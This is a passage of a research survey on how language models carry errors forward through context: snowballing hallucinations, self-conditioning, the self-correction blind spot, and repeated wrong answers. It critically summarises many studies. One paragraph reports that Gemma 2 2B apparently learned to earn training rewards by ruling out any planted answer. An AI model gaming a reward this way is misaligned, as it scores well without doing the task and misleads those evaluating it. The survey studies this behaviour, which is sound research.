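*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested whether models follow a document over an answer that exists only in their weights. It asked six models 1,294 questions, first without a document and then with one in which the answer was sometimes altered. When the model's own answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o followed the document 60.8% of the time and Claude Opus 31.3%. Both followed the document about 90% of the time when it was right and their own answer was wrong.

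Models were less likely to accept a document if its figure was far from their own answer, or if they were already confident in that answer. For example, the correct maximum daily dose of olanzapine for one use was 30 mg, and GPT-4o gave 20 mg from memory. It accepted an altered document that gave 45 mg but kept its answer of 20 mg when the document gave 300 mg. By that pattern, a model that had a figure of 400 only in its weights would probably accept a document that gave 340, which is close enough to be plausible. The latitude experiment suggests that the model would be less likely to change its figure once it had written it down. However, neither study tested whether a model would abandon a written answer for a document's, and newer models have since replaced the ones that Wu and colleagues tested.

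### Errors that models correct only in other people's text

Models can also leave an error in their own answer that they would correct in a user's message. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) put the same mistake either in the assistant's turn, which the model then continued, or in the user's message, which the model then answered. For example, if "The answer is 3" followed a question about 1 + 1 in the model's own turn, the model might stop there, but if a user had written it, the model might reply that the answer is 2.

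Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's turn ÷ accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

Accuracy is the share of cases in which the model reaches the correct final answer. The user condition shows how often the model can recover from the error at all, so the measure separates a lack of knowledge from a failure to use it. A model that recovers from 80% of errors in user messages but only 28.4% of the same errors in its own turn has a blind spot of 64.5%. Tsui found the same average across 14 open-weight models that answer without reasoning first. The test questions ranged from trivial sums to multi-step mathematics. The paper's 2026 revision reports a similar average of 62.8% on logic and object tracking.

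Adding the word "Wait" after the error often led the models to fix it, reducing the blind spot by 89.3%. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3 14B reached the right answer in 11.7% of cases, and adding "Wait" raised this to 86.8%. With reasoning on and no added word, it scored 84.3%.

Tsui traces the blind spot largely to training data. The typical example in several common datasets for training assistants contains no words that signal a correction, such as "wait" or "hold on", while the typical examples in two datasets generated by reasoning models contain 30 and 170. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of these two datasets reduced its blind spot by 76.0%.

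Tsui also looked for the role marker's effect inside two small models. The average difference in internal activity between the two conditions gave a direction that tracked whose turn contained the error. Shifting the activity towards the user condition made the models correct more errors in their own turn, including on tasks not used to find the direction. Adding "Wait" hardly moved the activity along this direction, so it seems to work in a different way.

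Reasoning models have small blind spots, and some recover from errors in their own turn slightly more often than from errors in user messages. A 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 recovered from 91.6% of planted errors in its own solutions to school maths problems and from 88.9% of those in user messages. Since most current models reason before they answer, the 64.5% average does not describe them well. However, reasoning does not necessarily remove choice-supportive bias. In the latitude task, o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, changed its answer in 18.1% of cases when that answer was visible and in 42.6% when it was hidden.

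The 64.5% average also depends on the errors being planted. When Tsui took mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as someone else's, the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the share of these errors that the models knew enough to catch, and warns against reading 64.5% as a rate for ordinary use.

In Tsui's test, the model is partway through an answer when the error is in its own turn, but starting a new one when the error is in a user message. The design cannot separate the effect of role from that of position, so the blind spot may partly reflect a tendency not to interrupt an answer. This differs from a long conversation such as the hall example, where by turn 12 the "400" is in a finished answer, the user has written several messages since, and the model is free to start again. Tsui measured a blind spot of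 41.4% in Claude Sonnet 4, but newer Claude models cannot take the same test because they do not accept unfinished answers.

### Moving the check to a new session

If a model judges its own turns poorly, one remedy is to have it review the work in a new session, without the conversation that produced it. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Song scored each review by F1, which combines the share of reported problems that were real with the share of planted errors it found.

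| Type of review | What the reviewer received | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| New session | The work alone | 28.6% |
| One review in the original session | The full conversation | 27.1% |
| New session with the original request | The request and the work | 23.8% |
| Second review in the original session | The full conversation and the first review | 21.7% |

A review in the new session clearly beat a second review in the original one (p = 0.004), but its lead over a single review in the original session could be due to chance (p = 0.26). Song's first version of the paper, from March 2026, had reported a clear advantage over a single review as well. Song withdrew that claim in the revision because the advantage came from one of three runs, and because Song could not confirm that the records of another run were unedited model output. In the first run the new session led 37.2% to 25.7%, but in the second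 it trailed 25.0% to 28.6%.

A language difference complicates even the comparison with a second review. The work and the reviews in the original session were in Korean, but the reviews in new sessions were in English. Claude may review better in English, but the scoring program compared the findings with Korean descriptions of the errors, so it may have given the English reviews too little credit.

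The results support using a new session for a second review, if one is worth doing at all. They give little reason to expect a large gain from hiding who wrote the work. On average, a review in a new session and a single review in the original session each found 1.4 of the five planted errors.

A reviewer in a new session also loses access to the evidence in the original conversation. If it received only the catering budget from turn 5, it would see 400 guests at £30 a head and a matching total of £12,000, but not the venue's page, which lists a capacity of 340. To catch the mistake, the reviewer would need that page, or a search tool and a reason to doubt the 400.

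## Error snowballing: a false claim becomes a premise

In the hall example, the model based its catering budget on a false capacity of 400, so the budget was too high. This is the simplest form of error snowballing, in which a false claim becomes a premise for further false claims. A model may also invent claims to defend the first one. If the user asks at turn 7 how such a small building holds 400 people, the model might reply that 280 sit in the stalls and 120 in a balcony, even though the hall has no balcony.

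A model that knows nothing about the hall might invent a balcony even without the earlier answer. One way to check is to ask about the balcony in a new conversation that doesn't mention the 400. If the model again describes a balcony, it has the wrong information. If it says there is none, the earlier answer probably led it to invent one. Snowballing also differs from self-conditioning, in which past mistakes lead to new ones that don't logically depend on them.

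### An answer first, reasons afterwards

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) named the effect in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. A hallucination is a fluent statement that is false or has no support. They counted a false claim as snowballed only if the model rejected it when asked about it separately. They tested GPT-4 and ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, on three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions.

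| Question | Correct answer | False evidence that a wrong answer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Is this number prime? | Always yes | A factorization |
| Did any US senator for this state attend this college? | Always no | A senator who fits both conditions |
| Do these 12 one-way flights connect one city to another? | Always no | A flight that isn't on the list |

A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token, and questions like these take a sequence of steps to answer. Yet ChatGPT and GPT-4 both gave "Yes" or "No" as their first token more than 95% of the time, before writing out any of those steps. ChatGPT got 60.1% of the questions wrong and GPT-4 got 83.4% wrong, and each time they went on to justify the wrong answer.

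One question was whether 9,791 is prime. It is, but GPT-4 began its answer with "No". It then had to continue from that word, and the usual continuation is a factorization. GPT-4 gave 13 × 751, which equals 9,763. When asked about each factor separately in a new session, GPT-4 correctly said that 9,791 is not divisible by 13 or by 751. The false factorization therefore probably came from the opening "No" and not from a gap in its knowledge.

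Across the three sets, ChatGPT recognized 67% of its false justifications on average, and GPT-4 recognized 87%. The published version of the paper (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2024) added LLaMA2-70B-chat, which recognized 94%. The models seem to have missed the rest because they lacked the relevant knowledge. For example, GPT-4 falsely claimed that Senator Willis Smith of North Carolina had gone to Dartmouth College, and it repeated the claim in the new session.

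These rates may overstate how well the models recognize their mistakes. No factor that a model proposes for a prime can be correct, so a model that said "no" to every question about divisibility would appear to recognize all its mistakes. But GPT-4 sometimes did more than say no. It had named John P. Hale as a New Hampshire senator who went to the University of Pennsylvania. In the new session, it confirmed that Hale had represented the state but gave his college as Bowdoin.

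### What reasoning first has changed

Zhang and colleagues also added "Let's think step by step" to each question so that the models would reason before answering. Errors fell to 9.4% for ChatGPT and 3.9% for GPT-4. Most current models reason before answering by default, so the original error rates no longer describe them.

However, a false step in the reasoning can also become a premise. With the new prompt, GPT-4 made only 58 mistakes in 1,500 questions, but 55 of them contained a claim that it rejected when asked about it separately. In one flight problem, ChatGPT listed three flights out of city E when there were only two, and then planned a route using the one it had made up.

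Models trained to reason are better at going back to correct their mistakes. Zhang and colleagues had suggested training on examples that start with a wrong solution, admit the mistake and then give the right one. Datasets generated by reasoning models contain many such corrections. Tsui offers the self-correction blind spot as an explanation of snowballing.

It is less clear how well reasoning models recover. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports that when errors were planted in the reasoning of several models, all of them corrected some, but only DeepSeek-R1 avoided a meaningful loss of accuracy. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) finds that the first step of two small reasoning models closely resembled their final conclusion, and it concludes that the ability of such models to correct themselves "appears to be overstated".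 The resemblance alone is weak evidence of snowballing, since a model that draws on the same knowledge throughout would also tend to reach a conclusion similar to its first step.

### The gap between a model and a stronger one

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, followed fabrications token by token. The method compares each model with a stronger one, called the oracle, which is usually the largest model in the same family. For any candidate token x, let p_M(x) be the probability the model gives it and p_O(x) the probability the oracle gives it. The gap between them is

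δ(x) = log p_M(x) − log p_O(x)

The gap is positive when the model rates a token as more likely than the oracle does. Its average over the tokens the model might pick is the bias, and its variance is the risk. By a standard identity,

average of δ² = bias² + risk

Suppose that after "The hall seats", a model gives 400 and 340 a probability of 0.5 each, while the oracle gives them 0.1 and 0.9. With natural logarithms, δ is 1.61 for 400 and −0.59 for 340. The bias is the average of these two values, 0.51, and the risk is 1.21, so risk makes up 82% of the average of δ².

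The bias can also be written as

bias = oracle's surprise − model's entropy

The oracle's surprise is higher when the oracle gives low probability to the tokens the model tends to pick. Here it is 1.20. Entropy measures the model's own uncertainty. It is zero when the model puts all its probability on one token and grows as the probability spreads over more options. Here it is 0.69, and subtracting it from the oracle's surprise gives a bias of 0.51, as before. If the oracle had also given each number a probability of 0.5, the bias and the risk would both be zero, but the model's entropy would still be 0.69. A model therefore cannot calculate its risk or its bias from its own probabilities, so the more interesting question is whether entropy at least rises and falls with the risk in practice.

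Chakrabarti found that entropy, bias and risk all jumped at the start of a fabrication, but only briefly. A Claude model with web search marked each claim in a response as supported or unsupported, and the fabrication started at the first token of the first unsupported claim. The figures below are for Qwen3 8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. The half-life is the number of tokens it took for half of the jump to disappear.

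| | Before | At the start | After settling | Half-life in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.57 | 1.39 | 0.63 | 0.2 |
| Bias | 0.29 | 1.19 | 0.38 | 2.8 |
| Risk (as a standard deviation) | 0.75 | 1.51 | 0.82 | 4.4 |

Across four sizes of Qwen3, entropy had a half-life of 0.2 to 0.9 tokens, while risk had a half-life of 3.4 to 4.6 tokens. Entropy probably falls faster because fluent text is easy to continue. Once the model has picked "400", the next word is almost certainly "people" or "guests", so its uncertainty drops. But the 400 stays in the text, and the model's predictions for what follows continue to differ from those of the oracle, which would have chosen another number.

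This matters for error detectors that rely on a model's uncertainty. One such method, semantic entropy, draws several answers and measures how much they disagree in meaning, with lower scores indicating more confidence. In the same four models, unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim scored 28–34% lower than the first in a run, even though they were nearly four times as common.

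Risk takes longer to fade than entropy, but the difference is brief. With a half-life of 4.4 tokens, only about 15% of the jump in risk remains after twelve tokens, a span shorter than many sentences. When Chakrabarti used DeepSeek-V3, a model from another family, as the oracle, the half-life fell to about 1.5 tokens for risk, compared with 0.4 for entropy. The false claim stays in the text for much longer.

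### Does one fabrication cause the next?

Chakrabarti compared how often claims were unsupported after an unsupported claim with how often they were unsupported after a supported one. The relative risk is the first rate divided by the second. Two claims about an obscure topic may both be false simply because the model knows little about it, so the table below covers only responses that contained both supported and unsupported claims.

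| Qwen3 model | Unsupported after a supported claim | Unsupported after an unsupported claim | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 74% | 80% | 1.08 |
| 1.7B | 48% | 68% | 1.40 |
| 4B | 39% | 60% | 1.54 |
| 8B | 29% | 50% | 1.71 |

Larger models made fewer unsupported claims, with or without an earlier fabrication, so the table doesn't support the paper's conclusion that bigger models are less reliable. The paper bases that conclusion on the relative risk, which rises from 1.08 to 1.71 with size. From 1.7B upward, though, a fabrication raised the chance that the next claim was unsupported by 20 or 21 percentage points whatever the model's size, and the relative risk grew only because the baseline rate fell.

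The paper's results on longer text show a similar pattern. On one set of prompts, about 63% of the smallest Qwen3 model's claims were unsupported at the start of a response and roughly 72% at the end. For the 32B model, the figures were about 11% and 28%. The larger model's rate rose more but was still far lower at the end than the smaller model's was at the start.

Obscure details tend to cluster within a response, so the table can't show that one error caused the next. To test that, Chakrabarti ran the oracle alongside the model and stepped in where the model gave an unusually low probability to the oracle's favorite token. The model then drew its next token from an adjusted distribution:

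q(x) ∝ p_M(x) × exp[−λ(δ(x) − μ)² + νδ(x)]

Here μ is the bias. The λ term should reduce the risk by making tokens less likely if their gap is far from the average in either direction. The ν term keeps the bias at its old value, so the change should not simply move the model toward the oracle's answers.

The share of unsupported claims in the rest of the response fell by 35–74% across six models from three families. For Qwen3 8B, it dropped from 34.6% to 12.8%. Response length hardly changed and the number of claims changed by at most 10%, so the models weren't just saying less. In the Qwen and OLMo models, adjustments meant to increase the risk brought little or no improvement, so the improvement didn't come merely from disturbing the process.

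These figures are an upper limit. Achieving them requires a stronger model at every step, and Chakrabarti chose the best setting for each model after seeing the results. Four of the six models had only about 20 test responses each. The adjustment also uses the probability the oracle assigns to every token, and the tokens it suppresses include those the model rates as far more likely than the oracle does. Some of the oracle's knowledge may therefore affect the output even though the bias stays fixed.

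A narrower experiment applied the change only between two consecutive fabrications and prevented 21–60% of the second fabrications. This result is harder to interpret because the experiment used only cases in which the second claim had been unsupported, and a new attempt would probably have fixed some of them without the change. For Qwen3 8B, 61–67% of the second claims were still unsupported after the change. That is higher than the 50% in the table above for claims that follow a fabrication with no intervention, though the samples differ.

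All of this concerns errors within one response. Chakrabarti tested models of up to 32 billion parameters with reasoning switched off, measured the relative risk only up to 8 billion in the main analysis, and did not cover dialogue or reasoning chains. Some of the effect should carry over to dialogue, since a model reads its earlier turns as part of the same sequence. But the jump in risk lasts for a few tokens, and hundreds may separate turn 2 from turn 5. If errors are linked across turns, the more likely cause is that the model rereads the false claim each time. A new user message also gives the model a chance to reason or run a search, which it doesn't have halfway through a sentence. The relative risk of 1.71 is therefore a poor guide to the chance that an error at turn 2 leads to another at turn 5.

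### From one turn to the next

*Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) directly tested the effect of history in conversations about pictures. An automated examiner generated a situation for each picture, such as a visually impaired person looking for a restroom, and asked a series of questions. Five open-weight models answered each question either with the earlier conversation included or without it.

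The researchers counted an object as hallucinated if a model mentioned it but the picture's annotations did not include it. Without history, 21–25% of the objects mentioned in each turn after the opening turns were hallucinated. With history, the rate began near 26%, rose to 30–32% within the first third of the conversation and then stayed at around 30%. The share of objects actually in the picture that the models mentioned also fell by 5.7 percentage points. According to Li and colleagues, models that could see their history tended to repeat and extend their earlier claims instead of describing new details.

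That fits snowballing, but other causes could contribute. Hiding the history also hides the examiner's earlier questions, some of which asked about things that weren't in the picture. Li and colleagues suggest that models may pay less attention to a picture as the text grows. Sometimes a follow-up question led a model to abandon a correct detail instead of building on it. The error rate also leveled off, when it should have kept climbing if every error led to more errors without limit.

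False premises from a user can spread in the same way. *MM-Snowball* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses six-turn conversations in which the user's third question assumes something that isn't in the picture. The fourth question refers to that thing with a word such as "it", and the fifth asks the model to draw a conclusion from it. At turn 6, the user tells the model to look closely at the picture again. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the eleven models.

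| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 3 | Turn 5 | Turn 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62 | 51 | 11 | 74 |
| GPT-5 | 68 | 47 | 49 | 78 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 65 | 61 | 65 | 76 |
| Seed-1.6 | 66 | 69 | 63 | 78 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash did badly at turn 5 but recovered when the user directed it back to the picture, so it could evidently still interpret the image. Some of that recovery may be due to an easier final question, since all four models did better at turn 6 than at turn 1. Kimi K2.5 and Seed-1.6 hardly declined by turn 5, so a false premise in the history doesn't necessarily lead to further errors. Older models were more vulnerable. *Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports that open models' performance fell by at least 31% when the conversation contained a hallucination.

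Evidence from text conversations is less direct. For *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) started 950 conversations about law, research, medicine and coding, with another language model playing the user. They asked for citations and checked whether the sources supported what the models had written. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 30% of cases even with web search. Hallucination rates rose in later turns. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the spread of earlier errors, but follow-up questions may also have been more specific and therefore harder. Reasoning reduced hallucinations, though more of it didn't always reduce them further. The questions were deliberately difficult, so these rates don't show how often false facts carry over in ordinary chats.

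### When the error gets into the goals

Errors can last even longer in an agent that writes its own summaries and plans. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes an agent that used Gemini 2.5 Pro to play the video game *Pokémon Blue*. Every 100 turns, the agent replaced the recent actions in its context with a summary, and every 1,000 turns it condensed those summaries. It also kept a list of goals.

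At one point in the game, a thirsty guard blocks the road until the player buys him a drink from a vending machine. In later remakes, he wants a special item called Tea, which doesn't exist in the original. Gemini confused the two versions several times and spent many hours looking for the Tea or trying to give it to the guard. The first error came from its training, but the report describes how such errors persist through "context poisoning", in which false information about the game gets into many parts of the context, including the goals and summaries, and could take a very long time to undo.

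A false claim is particularly hard to notice when it is part of a goal. "Find the tea" makes sense only if the tea exists, but it is an instruction and can't be true or false, so someone checking the context claim by claim might skip it. Each failed search then looks like a reason to search somewhere else, when it should count as evidence that there is no tea.

Every 25 turns, a second copy of Gemini criticized the agent's play and tried to point out hallucinations. But unlike the reviewers that Song started in new sessions, this copy read the same context as the player, and *Gemini 2.5* lists it among the causes of the agent's fixations. For a second game, the developer told Gemini to play as a complete newcomer and ignore what it knew about Pokémon. This prevented several of the mix-ups with other versions of the game, but it may also have deprived the agent of useful knowledge at a few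 critical points.

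## Self-conditioning: a record of errors invites more errors

In self-conditioning, a model errs more often when its history contains more of its own errors, even if the new step does not depend on those errors. Gemini's searches for the Tea were different because they all followed from one false belief about the game.

Suppose at turn 7 of the hall example the user asks for the width of the stage, 12 metres, in feet. The answer, about 39 feet, doesn't depend on whether the hall seats 400 people or 340. If the false capacity at turn 2 still makes the model more likely to get the conversion wrong, the effect is self-conditioning, not snowballing.

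Context rot also lowers accuracy in long conversations. To separate it from self-conditioning, an experiment has to keep the length of the history fixed and change only how many earlier answers are wrong.

### Guessing the author from the transcript

Most texts that a language model learns to predict have a single author. If a page of homework begins with three wrong sums, the fourth is more likely to be wrong too. A good predictor will therefore assign a higher probability to further mistakes.

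A small calculation shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose there are only two kinds of author. Careful authors get 2% of steps wrong, careless ones get 30% wrong, and 95% of authors are careful. Before reading anything, a predictor should expect an error rate of

0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 3.4%

After ten correct steps, Bayes' rule lowers the expected error rate to 2.1%. If three of the ten steps are wrong, the author is almost certainly careless, and the rate rises to 28%.

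That is the right forecast of what an unknown author will write next, but the user wants a correct answer, and the model is no worse at arithmetic than it was ten turns earlier.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) suggest an explanation of this kind in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They compare self-conditioning with in-context learning, in which a developer puts a few worked examples in the prompt and the model continues the pattern. A model could likewise continue a pattern of mistakes, drifting towards what they call a personality that makes errors. Their experiments measure how often models err but don't test whether the models represent an author, so simpler copying of patterns could explain much of the effect.

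Such patterns can be strong enough to override an instruction. The researchers ran into this problem when they told Gemma 3 models to reason step by step before each answer but removed the reasoning from earlier turns. After a few turns, the models stopped reasoning and gave bare answers like the ones in their history.

### A running total over a hundred turns

Sinha and colleagues wanted a task that a model could fail only by carrying it out badly. They gave each model a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn, the user named a word, and the model added that word's number to a running total. The model needed no outside knowledge, since the dictionary was in the prompt, and no plan, since the user chose the words.

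For example, if "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the total after two turns is 57. If "doubt" is −64, the next total should be −7. If the model wrongly gives 60 at the second turn and then answers −4, the researchers count −4 as correct, because 60 − 64 = −4. Their measure, turn accuracy, checks only whether the model updated its previous total correctly, so a later answer isn't marked wrong simply because it carries forward an old error.

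Apart from the two smallest models, all the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models were almost perfect at the first turn. If a model gets each turn right with a constant probability p, the number of turns it can complete before its chance of a perfect record falls to one half is

H = ln(0.5) ÷ ln(p)

A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have about a 50% chance of completing 69 turns without an error. For Qwen3 32B, the best of these models, that chance fell below 50% within 15 turns, so its accuracy averaged at most about 95.5% per turn. Accuracy on individual turns also declined as the conversation went on.

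To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones, controlled what share of them were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history has no errors, any loss of accuracy is due to length alone. Any further loss as the share of errors rises is due to self-conditioning.

| Models | Turn 100 after a fully correct history | Turn 100 as the share of errors rises |
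|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 and Gemma 3, without thinking | Less accurate than at turn 1, but better in larger models | Accuracy falls further |
| Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 235B, without thinking | Nearly perfect | Accuracy falls |
| Qwen3, with thinking | Stable | Stable, even when every earlier answer is wrong |

Increasing model size therefore solved the problem of length, at least up to 100 turns, but did not prevent self-conditioning. Sinha and colleagues also say that self-conditioning increases with size, but this is harder to interpret because a model that starts near 100% accuracy has more to lose.

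The injected answers were not the model's real mistakes, and a history in which most sums are wrong is unusual. Sinha and colleagues also looked for the effect in ordinary agent work by reading annotated records of failed tasks. They estimated that self-conditioning resembled about 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of research tasks, 33% on a shopping test, and 48% on a test of simulated household tasks. But they counted cases in which an agent misjudged its progress because of its own earlier output, which is closer to snowballing. The percentages show that agents often get stuck in their own mistakes, but not how this happens.

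### What thinking changes

Sinha and colleagues offer two reasons why thinking might help. First, the reinforcement learning that teaches models like Qwen3 to think rewards correct results, which may weaken the habit of simply continuing the text. Second, the software removed the thinking from earlier turns, so the model had little of its past reasoning available on each new turn. The researchers also read the thinking and found that it did not refer to the model's earlier answers.

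Those answers are easy to ignore in this task because the user's messages still contain every word needed to recalculate the total. A coding agent that has lost most of its tool results has no comparable record to work from. The second explanation may also apply less to many current models, because they keep their earlier reasoning by default, unlike the Qwen3 models in this test.

Gemma 3 models prompted to reason step by step still self-conditioned when the researchers gave them artificial reasoning for the earlier turns, so writing out some reasoning was not enough by itself to prevent this. The result favours the explanation based on training, though the comparison isn't clean because an artificial history can contain a wrong look-up or a wrong sum, and the researchers could not easily control which.

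The researchers told models to verify the previous total before adding the next number, with mixed results. Gemma 3 improved in the early turns, but the extra text filled its context window and its accuracy then collapsed sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes in the check itself. Showing a model only its most recent turns worked better, but it suits tasks like this one, where the model needs only the latest total from earlier turns.

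### The same wrong answer several times over

*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) studied a more familiar situation, in which a user asks again and the model repeats its failed solution. In one version, the history contains the question and a wrong answer in the assistant's turn, sometimes repeated several times, before the user asks the question again. In the other, there is no earlier turn, and the user follows the question with "I think the correct answer is" and a wrong answer. In both versions, nobody tells the model that the answer is wrong.

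The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 43 problems about shapes in space.

| Model | No planted error | Same error in two assistant turns | Error suggested by the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6 | 16.6 | 17.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.6 | 79.3 | 68.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.9 | 38.1 | 41.3 |

The paper reports that scores fell by an average of 38% on these problems and 40% on coding, relative to the original scores. On the shape problems, the average loss was about 21 percentage points, but Claude lost only 5 points after errors in its own turns. For coding, the researchers gave each model 50 problems it had failed on its first try. Scores dropped by 36% after five wrong assistant turns and by 45% after a wrong suggestion from the user.

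Nam and colleagues tested three small open-weight models on six sets of multiple-choice questions, varying the number of repetitions. The average scores were as follows.

| Model | No error | One assistant error | Five assistant errors | One user error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 41.2 | 24.2 | 15.7 | 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 58.0 | 48.1 | 37.8 | 28.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 65.1 | 58.8 | 49.3 | 50.0 |

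The models counted the same evidence more than once. Increasing the repetitions from one to five lowered each model's score by another 8 to 10 points, or at least 14% of its original score.

In all three models, one error in the user's turn hurt performance more on average than one in the assistant's turn, but this varied by subject. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen3 4B scored 40.9% with no error, 36.4% after a user's error and 22.2% after one of its own. On disputed political and social claims, the larger models switched sides more often when the opposite view appeared as their own earlier reply than when it came from the user.

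These results don't exactly fit the definition of self-conditioning. The model faces the same question again, so it can go wrong just by copying the planted answer, and most of its mistakes come from doing so. The GPQA questions have four options, so a model that erred at random would pick the planted wrong option in a third of its mistakes. After ten repetitions, 75% to 99% of the mistakes by seven open-weight models matched the planted answer. This resembles the attachment to a visible answer that Kumaran and colleagues measured, except that here the answer is shown several times.

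Repetition also affected replies to requests that have no wrong answer. When the researchers sent Gemini 2.5 Pro the same everyday request 50 times, it gave an average of 49 different replies. When its history already contained five copies of one of those replies, the average fell to about 8. So the models were continuing patterns in their history, whether or not those patterns were errors.

Nam and colleagues conclude that a model's initial ability offers little protection, but their results vary by model and dataset. For GPT-4.1, accuracy on a problem without the error hardly predicted accuracy with it, but for Gemini 2.5 Pro the correlation was 0.73. Qwen3 4B fell only from 97.0% to 95.2% after five errors on ARC, a set of school science questions, but from 40.9% to 15.2% on GPQA Diamond. Secure knowledge seems to have helped at least that model.

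### Training on histories that contain mistakes

As a remedy, Nam and colleagues propose including such histories in training. They started from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts questions with known answers and training reinforces whatever led to a correct one. Their version adds wrong answers to the prompts, and the model is rewarded only if it answers correctly despite them.

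They trained the three small models on one set of logical reasoning questions and one set of social reasoning questions, and tested them on both those sets and others not used in training. Averaged over models and tasks, the new version raised accuracy by a relative 43% over ordinary reinforcement learning when the history contained assistant errors, and by 60% when the user made the error. The gains varied widely. With three assistant errors in the history, Gemma 2 2B rose from 24.8% to 62.8% on social reasoning, while Qwen3 4B scored 58.4% on logical reasoning, compared with 58.6% after ordinary training.

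Gemma 2 2B may have learned to rule out the planted answer rather than ignore it. After the new training, it got 14.1% of the GPQA Diamond questions right on a first attempt with a clean history, but 33.8% with the same wrong answer planted three times. Ignoring the planted answer could not have raised its score. But if every planted answer in training is wrong, a model can earn rewards by ruling out whatever option was planted, and a guess among the other three is right 33.3% of the time. The other two models showed no such jump. A model that rules out earlier answers would do badly in real conversations, where most of them may well be right.

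The training also did little to help models recover from their own mistakes during the test. Over three consecutive attempts at the GPQA questions, Qwen3 4B reached 54.0% after the new training and 53.0% after ordinary training. Nam and colleagues point out that recovering from a planted error only requires an ability the model already has, whereas a model that made the error itself may lack the ability to solve the problem.

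### Does thinking solve the problem?

The results for thinking models seem to conflict. Qwen3 was unaffected by a hundred turns of its own wrong totals, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, also a thinking model, lost 27 points after being shown one wrong answer twice.

In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested eleven reasoning models on difficult problems. They put one or two wrong solutions in the prompt and told the model to check each one before writing its own. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 13 hard problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition.

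| Model | No draft | One wrong draft |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2 | 90.4 |
| GPT-5 | 87.5 | 81.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8 | 55.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 54.8 | 31.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 18.8 |

The strongest models lost little. On the 2024 edition, one wrong draft made almost no difference to GPT-5 and none to Gemini 3 Pro. Qwen3 32B lost more than 23 points, although Sinha and colleagues found its model family to be immune.

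In the running-total task, each turn adds a new and very easy step, and nothing directs the model to its old answers. Cheng and colleagues instead gave the model a hard problem with a plausible attempt at it, often from another model, and made reading that attempt part of the task. Thinking may protect a model from old answers it doesn't need to read, but protect it less when it has to work through them.

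Most models did worse with a wrong draft than with no draft, even when the prompt said the draft was wrong. Cheng and colleagues studied this in the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. They represented each solution as a tree of operations and counted the changes needed to turn one tree into another. Solutions written after a wrong draft were closer to it in structure than solutions written without one, even when the prompt had flagged the draft as wrong.

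In another test, GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own previous attempt. Its accuracy fell with each round, while the accuracy of a majority vote among separate attempts kept improving.

### Errors as a Markov chain

In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) use a Markov chain to describe how errors persist. In a Markov chain, the probability of the next state depends only on the current state, which here is whether the latest answer was right or wrong. They ran 100 conversations of 20 turns for each combination of model and dataset, with similar questions placed one after another.

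For trivia questions, the averages across three open-weight models give this transition matrix:

| | Next answer right | Next answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| After a right answer | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| After a wrong answer | 0.56 | 0.44 |

If the last answer made no difference, the two rows would be the same. The researchers measure persistence by the trace, the sum of the diagonal from top left to bottom right, which would then be 1. Here it is

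0.68 + 0.44 = 1.12

The excess of 0.12 is also the difference between the two error rates, 0.44 and 0.32. In the long run, the share of wrong answers settles at

0.32 ÷ (0.32 + 0.56) ≈ 36.4%

The effect of an error fades fast, because each turn multiplies what remains of it by 0.12. The chance of a wrong answer is 44.0% one turn after an error, 37.3% after two and 36.5% after three. By this account, an error at turn 2 of the hall example would have no noticeable effect of this kind by turn 12. The real effect may last slightly longer, because Simhi and colleagues found that answers two and three turns back also had a small influence.

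Refusals persisted much more strongly. On one set of harmful requests, models refused 90% of the time after a refusal and 33% of the time after complying, which gives a trace of 1.57. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had traces of 1.02 to 1.14 on factual questions, much like the open models.

A trace above 1 doesn't prove that one error causes another, because similar questions were grouped together. A model with no knowledge of cricket, for example, would get several questions wrong in a row even without access to its history. Shuffling the questions lowered the traces for factual errors to 1.00 and 1.01. The researchers take this to mean that a change of topic breaks the influence of the past, but gaps in knowledge would explain the result equally well.

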